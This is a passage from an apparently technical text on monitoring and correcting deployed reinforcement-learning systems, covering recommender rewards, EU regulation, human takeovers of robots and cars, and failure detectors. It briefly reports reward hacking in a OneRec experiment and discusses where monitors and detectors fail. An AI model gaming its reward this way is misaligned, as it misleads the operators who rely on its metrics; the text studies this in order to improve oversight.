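Reward weights are the engineers' most powerful control. Horizon computed its reward by multiplying each logged metric by a weight and adding the results, and engineers could change the weights without rebuilding the data. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and sending a notification subtracts 0.2 from the reward. With a 10% chance of a click, the expected reward is −0.1, so the policy learns to drop the notification. If an engineer raises the click weight to 3, the expected reward becomes +0.1 and the policy learns to send it. Changing one weight can therefore reverse the policy's decision for a whole class of notifications. Because Facebook's threshold kept the overall share of notifications sent steady, sending these would have meant dropping others.

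**Content farms.** At Kuaishou, OneRec beat the older system on many business metrics. But without additional filters, it showed many more videos from content farms, which mostly recycle and clip other people's material. Staff worried about how these videos' growing share of what users saw would affect the platform. They set a target share and, whenever the videos exceeded it, multiplied their reward by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a recycled video's reward would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, below that of an ordinary video with a reward of 0.5.

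A new reward in OneRec's reinforcement learning reduced exposure to content farms by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. The OneRec team did not test whether reinforcement learning had also caused the problem, which could have come from the model's ordinary training on past viewing. A filter would have worked immediately and been easier to reverse, whereas a new reward takes effect only through further training.

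**Invalid recommendations.** In another case, reinforcement learning was clearly responsible. OneRec represents each video as a short sequence of codes, and many possible sequences are invalid because they match no video. After the team added reinforcement learning, more than half of the sequences the model generated were invalid. Training had lowered the probability of low-scoring videos so much that some valid codes became about as unlikely as invalid ones.

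The engineers found this by counting valid outputs, and added a reward for validity. Their first version checked only the model's five most probable outputs out of 128. Those five soon became 100% valid, so an operator watching only them would have thought the problem was solved, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When the engineers checked five outputs at random instead, overall validity reached 95%.

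**Popular videos getting more popular.** Before YouTube added importance weights, its reinforcement learning policy favoured videos partly because earlier recommenders had shown them often. Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with ten items, where item $i$ earned a reward of $i$ and the old policy showed the worst items most. Without correction, the new policy settles on

$$\pi(i)=\frac{i\,(11-i)}{220}$$

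Without the correction, the policy gives the best item a probability of 10/220, or 4.5%, the same as the worst. With the correction, it learns to choose the best item every time. In the live system, the engineers plotted nominations against each video's earlier popularity and found that the correction had nearly tripled the share of nominations going to videos outside the top popularity ranks.

Engineers can also change the reward because it no longer reflects what they want to improve. In one OneRec experiment, the reward was the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. A change to the training method raised that prediction by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributed this to slight *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its reward without achieving what the reward is meant to measure. A reward that also took account of responses such as likes brought small gains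 in watch time, time in the app and videos viewed.

### What users and regulators ask for

An engineer mostly wants to know whether one version is better than another on average. A user is more likely to ask why the feed keeps showing a certain kind of video and how to make it stop. Auditors and regulators need evidence that the company looked for harm and acted on what it found. The European Union's Digital Services Act sets duties for each of these purposes:

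| Duty | Article | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of the recommender and any options to change them | 27 | Users |
| Offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling | 38 | Users |
| Assess systemic risks, including those from the recommender's design | 34 | Regulators and auditors |
| Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | 35 | Users and regulators |
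| Pay for an independent audit every year | 37 | Auditors |
| Give regulators and approved researchers data, and explain the recommender to regulators on request | 40 | Regulators and researchers |

Article 27 applies to online platforms, except those run by small companies. The others apply only to very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) and very large search engines. Companies that run these services must assess risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A major change to the reward could plausibly count as such a feature.

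On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. The preliminary findings rest on Articles 34 and 35 and have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok can still contest them. In February it called earlier findings about its addictive design "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made findings against Instagram and Facebook that also covered personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook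 Violate Digital Services Act*).

The Commission's announcement does not say whether TikTok's feed uses reinforcement learning, and the case doesn't depend on it. Investigators studied internal documents and about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the harm came from repetition. A filter that checks each video separately would pass all of them. To catch the problem, engineers would need a guardrail that measures how much of each person's feed deals with one subject over days or weeks, and would need to check the worst-affected users as well as the average.

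The Commission also found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. It wants recommendations to follow what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as watch time, the main signal in Kuaishou's newer reward. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would stop platforms from relying on engagement alone when recommending content to children.

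The interests of engineers and users can diverge sharply in an experiment, as a case at TikTok shows. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. TikTok's internal review found that 73% of the more than 7,500 videos the teenager had viewed in the previous two weeks had themes of sadness or personal struggle, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). The review does not establish that the change would have prevented the death, and neither article says whether reinforcement learning was involved.

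A large held-back group gives engineers a precise measurement, but when the change is meant to make users safer, everyone in the group remains exposed to a risk the company already knows about. The extra precision may also have been of little use, because on the same assumption about variation as before, engineers could still have detected a change in engagement of about 0.3% with a group of one million.

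## Human takeovers and corrections in robots and vehicles

A robot's supervisor may have less than a second to intervene, while engineers who run a recommender can usually take days to decide whether to restore an earlier model. An object that slips from a gripper half a metre up hits the floor in about 0.3 seconds, and most people need at least 0.2 seconds to react to a simple signal. If a supervisor takes half a second to react, an arm that receives 50 commands a second will have carried out 25 more by then.

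That leaves no time to read an explanation. The supervisor needs a warning, a way to stop the robot, and a safe state for it to stop in. An explanation becomes useful later, when someone has to prevent a repeat.

The safe state depends on the machine, because cutting the power can cause an accident of its own:

| Machine | Risk of cutting the power at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Legged robot on stairs | It collapses and falls | Lower the body to the ground, then cut the power |
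| Arm holding a heavy part | It may drop the part | Stop moving but keep hold |
| Car in fast traffic | It slows unexpectedly in front of other cars | Return speed control to the driver |

These responses should work without the learned policy, since the policy itself may be failing. The fastest ones also have to be automatic, like the trips in a chemical plant. People choose the thresholds beforehand and decide afterwards whether the machine may restart.

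### Google's waste-sorting robots

In 2021 and 2022, robots from Google and its sister company Everyday Robots sorted rubbish in three office buildings. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of 23 robots serving 30 waste stations, each with bins for recycling, compost and landfill. About once a second, a robot chose a movement of its arm or base. Its action-value function estimated the chance that each candidate movement would lead to a misplaced object ending up in the right bin.

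Three automatic protections limited the damage a bad choice could do:

- The program considered only arm positions in a box around the trays, and base positions in a rectangle in front of the station.
- A movement ended early if any part of the robot except its fingers was about to hit something that its depth sensors had mapped.
- All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object.

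None of these can detect that a robot has gently placed a bottle in the compost. People looked at images of each attempt afterwards and marked whether the robot had sorted an object, and their marks became the reward. The team retrained the policy on all the data after each week or so of operation, so correcting a particular mistake could easily take more than a week.

Engineers traced faults partly by rebuilding common scenes from the offices in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots could practise on them repeatedly. One fault was that robots in early experiments immediately gave up on crisp packets, both in simulation and in reality. The simulator had treated packets as rigid, and a robot can hardly pick up a flat, rigid packet, so the policy had learned not to try. The engineers made the simulated packets flexible so that the policy could learn to press down and pinch.

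Someone watching the robot would have seen only that it stopped. It might have failed to recognise the packet, treated it as correctly sorted, or found no promising way to grasp it. The final system's records could help an engineer tell these cases apart, because a vision program marked every misplaced object with a coloured dot. If the packet had a dot but every movement had a low predicted chance of success, the engineer could start by investigating the grasp.

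On an arranged scene, the robots did about equally well in the classrooms (92.7% success) and the offices (93%). Ordinary office waste was harder. The robots removed 53% and 52% of misplaced waste by weight during two quiet periods in the pandemic, but only 39% once more people had returned. Herzog and colleagues attribute the fall to more varied waste, including overflowing bins and packaging too large to grasp. The two earlier figures are less certain because they come from only 15 and 51 station visits, compared with 277 in the last period.

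### Tracing falls in Spot

When a walking robot slips, its controller has to recover without help. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* explains how the company added a learned policy to the walking controller of Spot, its four-legged robot for inspecting factories and other sites.

The older controller predicted the results of dozens of step patterns in under a millisecond, scored them and used the best. It averaged hundreds of hours between falls, but changing the scoring to prevent one kind of fall could cause another. The learned policy handles the part of the strategy that engineers found hard to program, and a conventional controller still does the rest. Training used over a million simulations with varied stairs, surfaces and friction.

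Before sending the policy to customers, the company ran it on a test fleet that operates around the clock, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total. Engineers track the fleet's performance on a dashboard and review its logs. If they can reproduce a robot's fall in simulation, they add it to either the training scenarios or the tests. Keeping some falls for the tests is important because a policy trained on a particular fall may learn to avoid it without becoming steadier in other situations.

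A large fleet is necessary because falls are rare. Suppose that Spot falls once every 500 hours, which gives four falls a week across the fleet, and that a new policy halves the rate. If falls are independent and each version runs for $n$ weeks, the difference is twice its typical random variation when

$$4n-2n\ge 2\sqrt{4n+2n}$$

This requires $n\ge 6$, or at least six weeks of the whole fleet's time for each version. A customer with one robot could not tell the two versions apart within a year. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but gives no new figure.

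The method works only for falls that the simulator can reproduce. If a real oily floor behaves differently from the simulated one, engineers may replay the scene many times without seeing the robot slip. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, measured the mismatch between simulation and reality for another learned controller on the same robot. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far the simulated readings would have to shift, on average, to match the real ones. A large distance would give engineers reason to suspect the simulator, but if the readings match and the robot still falls, they have more reason to suspect the policy or its reward.

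### Drivers in the 100-car traffic test

On a crowded motorway, one driver's braking can grow into a stop-and-go wave as each driver behind brakes a little harder. Cars that hold a steadier speed can weaken the wave. Over five mornings in November 2022, a group of universities tested this with 100 specially equipped cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers. The week also included controllers based on mathematical models, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), so results for the whole fleet do not measure reinforcement learning alone. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, Mcquade and colleagues, 2024) explains how the organisers simulated the traffic beforehand to check the cars' routes.

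Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* reports that volunteers drove cars in which a new controller overrode the adaptive cruise control. A central program sent the controller target speeds over the mobile network. The cars had level 2 automation, which requires the driver to supervise throughout and be ready to take over.

A test of a single Toyota RAV4 on the same motorway shows more clearly how a takeover worked, although its controller was model-based and not learned. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) explains that certain events could switch the controller off without any action by the driver, as they can with ordinary cruise control. The driver then took over, restored a suitable gap to the car ahead and switched the controller back on. If traffic was likely to stay below 20 mph for a while, the driver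 in effect returned to advisory mode, following the controller's commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the computer so that the driver could watch the road.

The gap to the car ahead determines how much time the driver has to react. At 15 metres a second (34 mph), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to take over travels 22.5 metres before braking. If both cars then brake equally hard from the same speed, any gap shorter than that ends in a collision. A controller that closes the gap and then switches itself off leaves the driver too little time to avoid a collision, whatever explanation it gives.

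To trace odd braking afterwards, an engineer needs to know what the surrounding cars did. Part of the motorway was unusually well equipped to record this. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), a paper on a learned system for setting speed limits on the same road, describes 276 cameras along 4.2 miles. Software turns their video into a path for each vehicle. The engineer also needs a record of which software version each car was running, since the 100-car test used dozens.

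An engineer could also replay a recorded journey to check whether the controller brakes in the same place again. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulator in which the lead car repeats a real journey, followed by one car with a learned controller and typically 24 simulated human drivers. But the simulator has only one lane, so it would be a poor guide if the trouble began with a car cutting in.

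### How a takeover becomes training data

In these three cases, engineers collected failures and retrained the policy later. A supervisor who takes over can also show the robot what it should have done. HIL-SERL, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, uses such corrections while training is still running. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach robot arms tasks such as inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt:

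1. A person steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A program learns from them to recognise success in camera images, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The person demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times.
3. The policy starts to practise while the person watches, holding a knob that can steer the arm in three dimensions.
4. When the policy gets stuck or is heading for trouble, the person takes over, and the person's actions replace the policy's.
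5. The program saves the corrected segment in two stores, one for human examples and one for everything that happens during practice. The policy's own actions go only into the practice store.
6. Training draws half of its examples from each store, updates the value function and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

Drawing equally from the two stores gives corrections a lot of influence. If the human store holds 2,000 steps and the practice store 40,000, training will draw a corrected step 21 times as often as one of the policy's own steps.

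The value function learns from the results of the policy's own attempts as well as from the corrections, so the policy can find faster movements than the person showed it. On average, the policy finished tasks 1.8 times as fast as one that only imitated people.

The corrections made a large difference on some tasks. With them, the policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts at both inserting memory and assembling a car dashboard. Without them, but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, it succeeded in 48% of attempts to insert memory and never assembled the dashboard. Imitation learning with a similar number of corrections succeeded in 29% and 41% of attempts, respectively. The policy reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan without corrections, perhaps because a person can do little to improve such a quick movement as it happens.

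Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The share of time under human control fell to zero as training went on. Like the butadiene column's 35 days without a takeover, a perfect record does not rule out failures. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 attempts in a row about 5% of the time. The team tested the assembly of a complete shelf only ten times, and a policy that fails 25% of the time would pass all ten about 6% of the time.

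### Corrections on longer jobs

In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related method, RECAP, to jobs with many steps. The company started with a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It collected attempts, some with corrections, and retrained the model between rounds of practice.

People mark each attempt as a success or failure. Apart from a large penalty for failure, every step costs 1, so the value function learns to predict minus the number of steps left. The program then estimates how much each action helped:

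$$A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{49}r_{t+i}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the predicted value at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward for each of the next 50 steps. If the predicted number of steps left falls from 1,000 to 900, the result is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast. If the robot drops a cup and the prediction rises to 1,400, the result is −450.

The program labels an action "positive" if its result is above a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualified. During training, the model receives this label along with the images and learns what both good and bad actions look like. When deployed, it receives the "positive" label and produces actions of that kind.

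Corrections always receive the positive label. This is reasonable if supervisors always correct well, but when a supervisor jerks the arm away in alarm, training also treats that motion as a good example.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | 50% more items an hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Output more than doubled, failures about halved |
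| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Output more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Output doubled |

These counts describe the company's data collection and don't measure how often the finished robot needed help. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. A robot that starts a coffee every 200 seconds and fails 10% of the time would still fail almost twice an hour, so someone would need to stay nearby. Output on the box task fell after the first round of training, then rose in the second.

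Amin and colleagues say that corrections work best for large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the task, people correct inconsistently, and they cannot easily improve details such as speed. On the T-shirt task, the policy became almost as fast as the expert who gave the demonstrations, which made it hard to correct at all.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value function around the actions people chose, and compares the result with HIL-SERL and two other methods on five real tasks. It measures the robot's unaided success separately from the amount of human help. Without this separation, a supervisor who rescues every attempt can make a poor policy look perfect.

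A single intervention rate can also be misleading. Luo, Xu and colleagues measure it as the share of time steps under human control. By this measure, one ten-second takeover counts the same as ten one-second takeovers, although the supervisor had to notice a problem ten times in the second case. The rate could also fall because the supervisor has become less attentive, so it should be checked against results from trials in which nobody may intervene.

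### Faults that corrections can hide

A correction shows the policy a better action without identifying why the old one failed. Suppose a robot starts missing a cup by two centimetres. A supervisor nudges the arm to the left each time, the policy learns from the nudges, and the misses stop. If the cause was a loose camera, the policy has learned to compensate for it, and the robot will start missing on the other side when a technician tightens the camera. BCOOLER could have had a similar problem after someone repaired the sensor whose error it had learned.

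If sunlight on the cup caused the misses, the nudges may help only at that time of day. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that recent methods of this kind do not explicitly address robustness to visual changes. To find the cause, an engineer would have to change one thing at a time, such as by closing the blinds and then checking the camera mount, and run enough attempts under each condition to see a difference. It is best to do this before retraining, because the misses may no longer occur afterwards.

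The value function can narrow the search. Amin and colleagues plotted its predictions over whole attempts and found that they dropped when the robot made a mistake. Such a plot could take an engineer straight to the right few seconds of video. Luo, Xu and colleagues looked for moments when precision matters most, by adding small random changes $\epsilon$ to the robot's action and calculating

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\epsilon}\bigl[Q(s,a+\epsilon)\bigr]$$

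If this variance is high, a slightly different movement would change the predicted outcome a lot. A supervisor could use the variance to decide when to watch closely. But neither method can distinguish a loose camera from a patch of sunlight.

Removing a fault without knowing its cause is sometimes good enough. Physical Intelligence's robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of training with a strict definition of success, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this worked without any corrections, but an appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Somebody first had to notice the collar and decide that it mattered. If the people marking the attempts had ignored it, shirts with the collar facing the wrong way would have counted as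 successes, and more training would have reinforced the mistake.

Rescues can also distort the value function. Suppose the policy succeeds only 20% of the time after gripping a part at an angle, and a supervisor rescues half of the attempts that would otherwise fail. The recorded success rate will be 60%, so the value function's estimate for the bad grip may become too high. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success because such takeovers inflate the value predictions and can make training unstable.

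An operator who takes over quickly also can't tell whether the robot would have recovered by itself. When the Berkeley researchers forced a gripper open during a task, the policy often picked the object up again. A supervisor who always stepped in at the first slip would never have seen this. It is worth letting some attempts run to the end when a mistake can't hurt anyone or break anything expensive.

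## Detecting behaviour nobody expected

Letting a robot's mistake run its course is safe only if somebody notices it, and nobody can check a cooling plant's decisions every five minutes for years. Operators can leave some of this work to a *detector*, a program that turns measurements into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they compare, which largely determines which faults they miss.

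| Comparison | What goes in | What raises the alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements with limits | Sensor readings and a list of limits | A reading beyond its limit | Limits nobody wrote down, and faulty sensors with normal readings |
| Actions with a baseline controller | Both controllers' choices in the same situation | A large or lasting difference | Mistakes that both controllers make |
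| Inputs with training data | Current observations and a summary of the training data | An unusual reading or combination of readings | Bad decisions in familiar conditions |
| Predicted with actual outcomes | A model's forecast and the result | A large forecast error | Faults already present in the model's training data |
| Recent with past behaviour | A running record of measurements or actions | A lasting change | Faults present from the start, and often brief ones |

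Even the simplest comparison depends on clean data. At the BCOOLER sites, Luo and colleagues found sensors stuck at one value, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the written limits. If a limit of 45 means degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, the alarm will not sound until the chilled water reaches 113°F.

Comparing recent with past behaviour can reveal changes too small to notice on any one day. The *cumulative sum* method adds up small deviations:

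$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is today's value, $\nu$ is its normal average, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose a chiller that normally uses 100 kWh for a given amount of cooling starts using 102. With $k=0.5$, the sum grows by 1.5 a day and passes a threshold of 10 on the seventh day, whereas an alarm set at 105 kWh would never go off.

A lasting change can also be an improvement. Luo and colleagues note that chillers slowly lose efficiency as dirt and mineral scale build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. A detector that looks for changes in both directions would raise an alarm after a successful cleaning.

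### Inputs outside the training range

One common way to recognise conditions that a policy has rarely met is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an observation lies from the average training observation, given how the measurements normally vary together:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The current measurements are $x$, and their averages in the training data are $\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. For two measurements that lie $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations from their averages and have correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

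$$d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

In an invented plant, the outdoor temperature averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and cooling demand averages 500 kW with a standard deviation of 100 kW. Their correlation is 0.9, because hot days need more cooling. At 27.5 °C and 650 kW, both measurements are 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 1.5. At 27.5 °C and 350 kW, it is 6.7. Neither reading is unusual by itself, so separate limits on temperature and demand would miss the combination. The operator still has to find out whether a flow meter has failed or the building is empty for a public holiday.

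Camera images contain too many numbers to use directly, so *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) condenses a rice-scooping robot's camera images and position into 1,056 numbers and uses those to calculate the distance. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses a similar distance to switch automatically between a learned controller and another kind. Automatic switching is fast, but every false alarm takes the learned controller out of service.

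*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. It fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. The score below is the chance that the detector rates a moment after the fault began as more abnormal than a moment from the same part of a normal flight. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fault | Best-performing comparison | Score |
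|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Patterns over a short period | 99.9% |
| Sudden shift in the readings | Inputs with training data | 99.7% |
| Engine command sticks | Inputs with training data | 92% |
| Lander's motion changes gradually | Predicted with actual outcomes | 87% |
| Readings arrive late | Predicted with actual outcomes | 70% |
| Motion changes only when the main engine fires | Predicted with actual outcomes | 64% |

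Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal value, but out of date. Across all nine faults, the best forecast-error detector averaged 87%, Mahalanobis distance 65% and the cumulative sum about 50%. Forecast errors beat the cumulative sum even on gradual change, which the cumulative sum should have been well suited to detect. The ranking comes from one simulated task and one set of settings, so a plant engineer should test several detectors on the plant's own records.

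### Choosing the threshold

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from past successful runs and limits the rate of false alarms. In its simplest form, an engineer records the highest score in each of $n$ successful runs, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses

$$\eta=S_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score, $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If a new successful run is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, above the threshold.

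Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary during a run:

$$\eta_t=\mu_t+h_t$$

The average score of successful runs at time $t$ is $\mu_t$. The method chooses the margin $h_t$ so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This helps if scores normally rise at a certain point, such as when the robot grasps an object.

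The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while catching hardly any failures. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Xu and colleagues gave a robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a green towel instead of the usual white or grey, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky. Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new conditions can help, but somebody first has to collect those runs while the detector keeps raising false alarms.

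### Robot failure detectors and a simple clock

Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, is trained only on successful runs, so engineers don't have to collect examples of every possible failure. The robots in their tests had learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but the detector uses only observations and actions. They report a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, using the best version for each test. An operator has to choose a version beforehand, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

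The detector in *SAFE* (2025) also learns from failures. It uses signals inside a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and takes less than a millisecond per decision. In simulated tasks it had not trained on, it averaged 78% on a measure like the lunar-lander one, compared with 74% for the best of the simpler methods.

Both papers give alarm times relative to the run. Xu and colleagues' best detector usually raised its alarm before an average successful run would have finished, whereas an older method that checks whether successive plans agree usually raised it afterwards. But the supervisor needs to know how long before the damage the alarm comes. Many of the alarms illustrated in the two papers coincide with something visible, such as an object slipping from the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from carrying on empty-handed, but it comes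 too late to save the object. *SAFE*, which also uses hand-marked start times for each failure, suggests that some alarms may come before the failure begins.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, found a flaw in the way researchers often score such detectors. A successful run usually ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps will therefore catch most failures and few successes, without using a single sensor. Li and colleagues compared such a clock with FIPER, a detector published in 2025, by balanced accuracy:

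| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The last column includes only runs that were still going a quarter of the way to the time limit. The clock scores 50% there because it treats them all alike. FIPER beats 50% on some tasks, but by much less than its whole-run scores suggest.

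Li and colleagues confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated runs. When every run continued for a fixed time, the clock's balanced accuracy was 50%. When they ended the same runs at the moment of success, it rose to 96.5%. Mittag and colleagues found a similar problem. The scores of one of their detectors changed over the course of a normal flight, so it looked good until they compared faulty and normal flights at the same times.

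FIPER does have an advantage over the clock, which tends to raise alarms late. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms. Li and colleagues say *SAFE* also limits the problem by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. They did not retest *SAFE*'s trained detectors or audit FAIL-Detect's published results.

In a separate test on 1,248 simulated runs, adding camera images to data on the robot's own positions and actions raised the same kind of ranking score by 0.35 percentage points, well short of the researchers' target of 2. They conclude that nobody has yet established useful early warning of failures. A supervisor can already see how long a run has taken, so a detector should have to predict failure better than elapsed time does before anyone relies on it.

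### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be quite accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month. If the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of normal decisions, the operator gets about 86 false alarms. If one decision is a real fault and the detector catches 90% of such faults, it adds an average of 0.9 true alarms. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

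$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,c}{p\,c+(1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of decisions that are faults, $c$ is the share of faults that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. With $p=1/8{,}640$, $c=0.9$ and $f=0.01$, about 1% of alarms are real.

These false alarms come to about three a day, which would hardly overload a control room, but operators could learn to ignore all alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,600.

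False alarms tend to come in clusters, because the same unusual weather can keep a score high for hours. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, in which case the chance of three together would be one in a million. Waiting for the third alarm also adds a ten-minute delay. It may be better to log weak alarms for engineers to review each week, and to interrupt the shift staff only when a limit is at risk.

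### What alarms caught in two health trials

Published incident logs from learned controllers are rare, but two health trials provide them. In Oralytics, a policy decided twice a day whether to send each of 79 people a phone prompt about brushing their teeth. In MiWaves, another policy sent prompts to 122 young adults to help them use less cannabis. Both policies kept learning during the trials. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, describe how the teams sorted possible problems by severity in advance:

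- **Red** problems threaten participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, such as far too many prompts. They need immediate attention.
- **Yellow** problems stop the policy from learning or from adapting to each person. Engineers get an automatic email but have more time to respond.
- **Green** problems need a written record so that researchers can allow for them in the analysis.

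The teams also agreed on fallbacks. If the Oralytics program failed, the app used a saved schedule that covered up to 70 days. If the program could not create a proper schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. Random choice is an acceptable fallback when an unnecessary prompt does little harm, but it would be unsuitable for running a chiller.

| Trial | Incident | What happened next |
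|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The learning program crashed twice | Phones used the latest saved schedule |
| Oralytics | The program lost its database connection three times | It chose prompts at random |
| Oralytics | App data were missing or unreadable on two occasions | The program left them out of training |
| Oralytics | Some participants received blank schedules | Staff noticed, and engineers fixed a timeout the next business day |
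| MiWaves | The server ran short of memory twice | Engineers added memory and a new alarm, which later went off once |
| MiWaves | Participants received decisions meant for other people | Engineers fixed the participant list within a day |

All of these were problems with software or data. The mix-up in MiWaves began when staff removed fraudulent participants but the change didn't reach the learning program. Each remaining person could still have received a reasonable number of prompts, so a limit on that number might not have revealed the mix-up. The learning program was working normally when the blank schedules went out, and staff noticed them only by looking at a dashboard.

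The checks for too many or too few prompts never went off in either trial. This is some evidence against gross errors, but little evidence about whether the policies sent prompts to the people who would benefit. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) points out that, until the trial has finished, researchers cannot validate a policy that keeps learning.

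### Improvements that set off alarms, and faults that don't

An alarm for unfamiliar behaviour doesn't show whether the behaviour is bad. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint and the unusually cold winter water at Google could both have set off a detector that compared actions with the baseline controller's. Lowering the detector's threshold would flag more improvements as well as more faults. To tell them apart, the operator needs to see results for the whole plant, and may need to let the new behaviour continue for a while under close watch.

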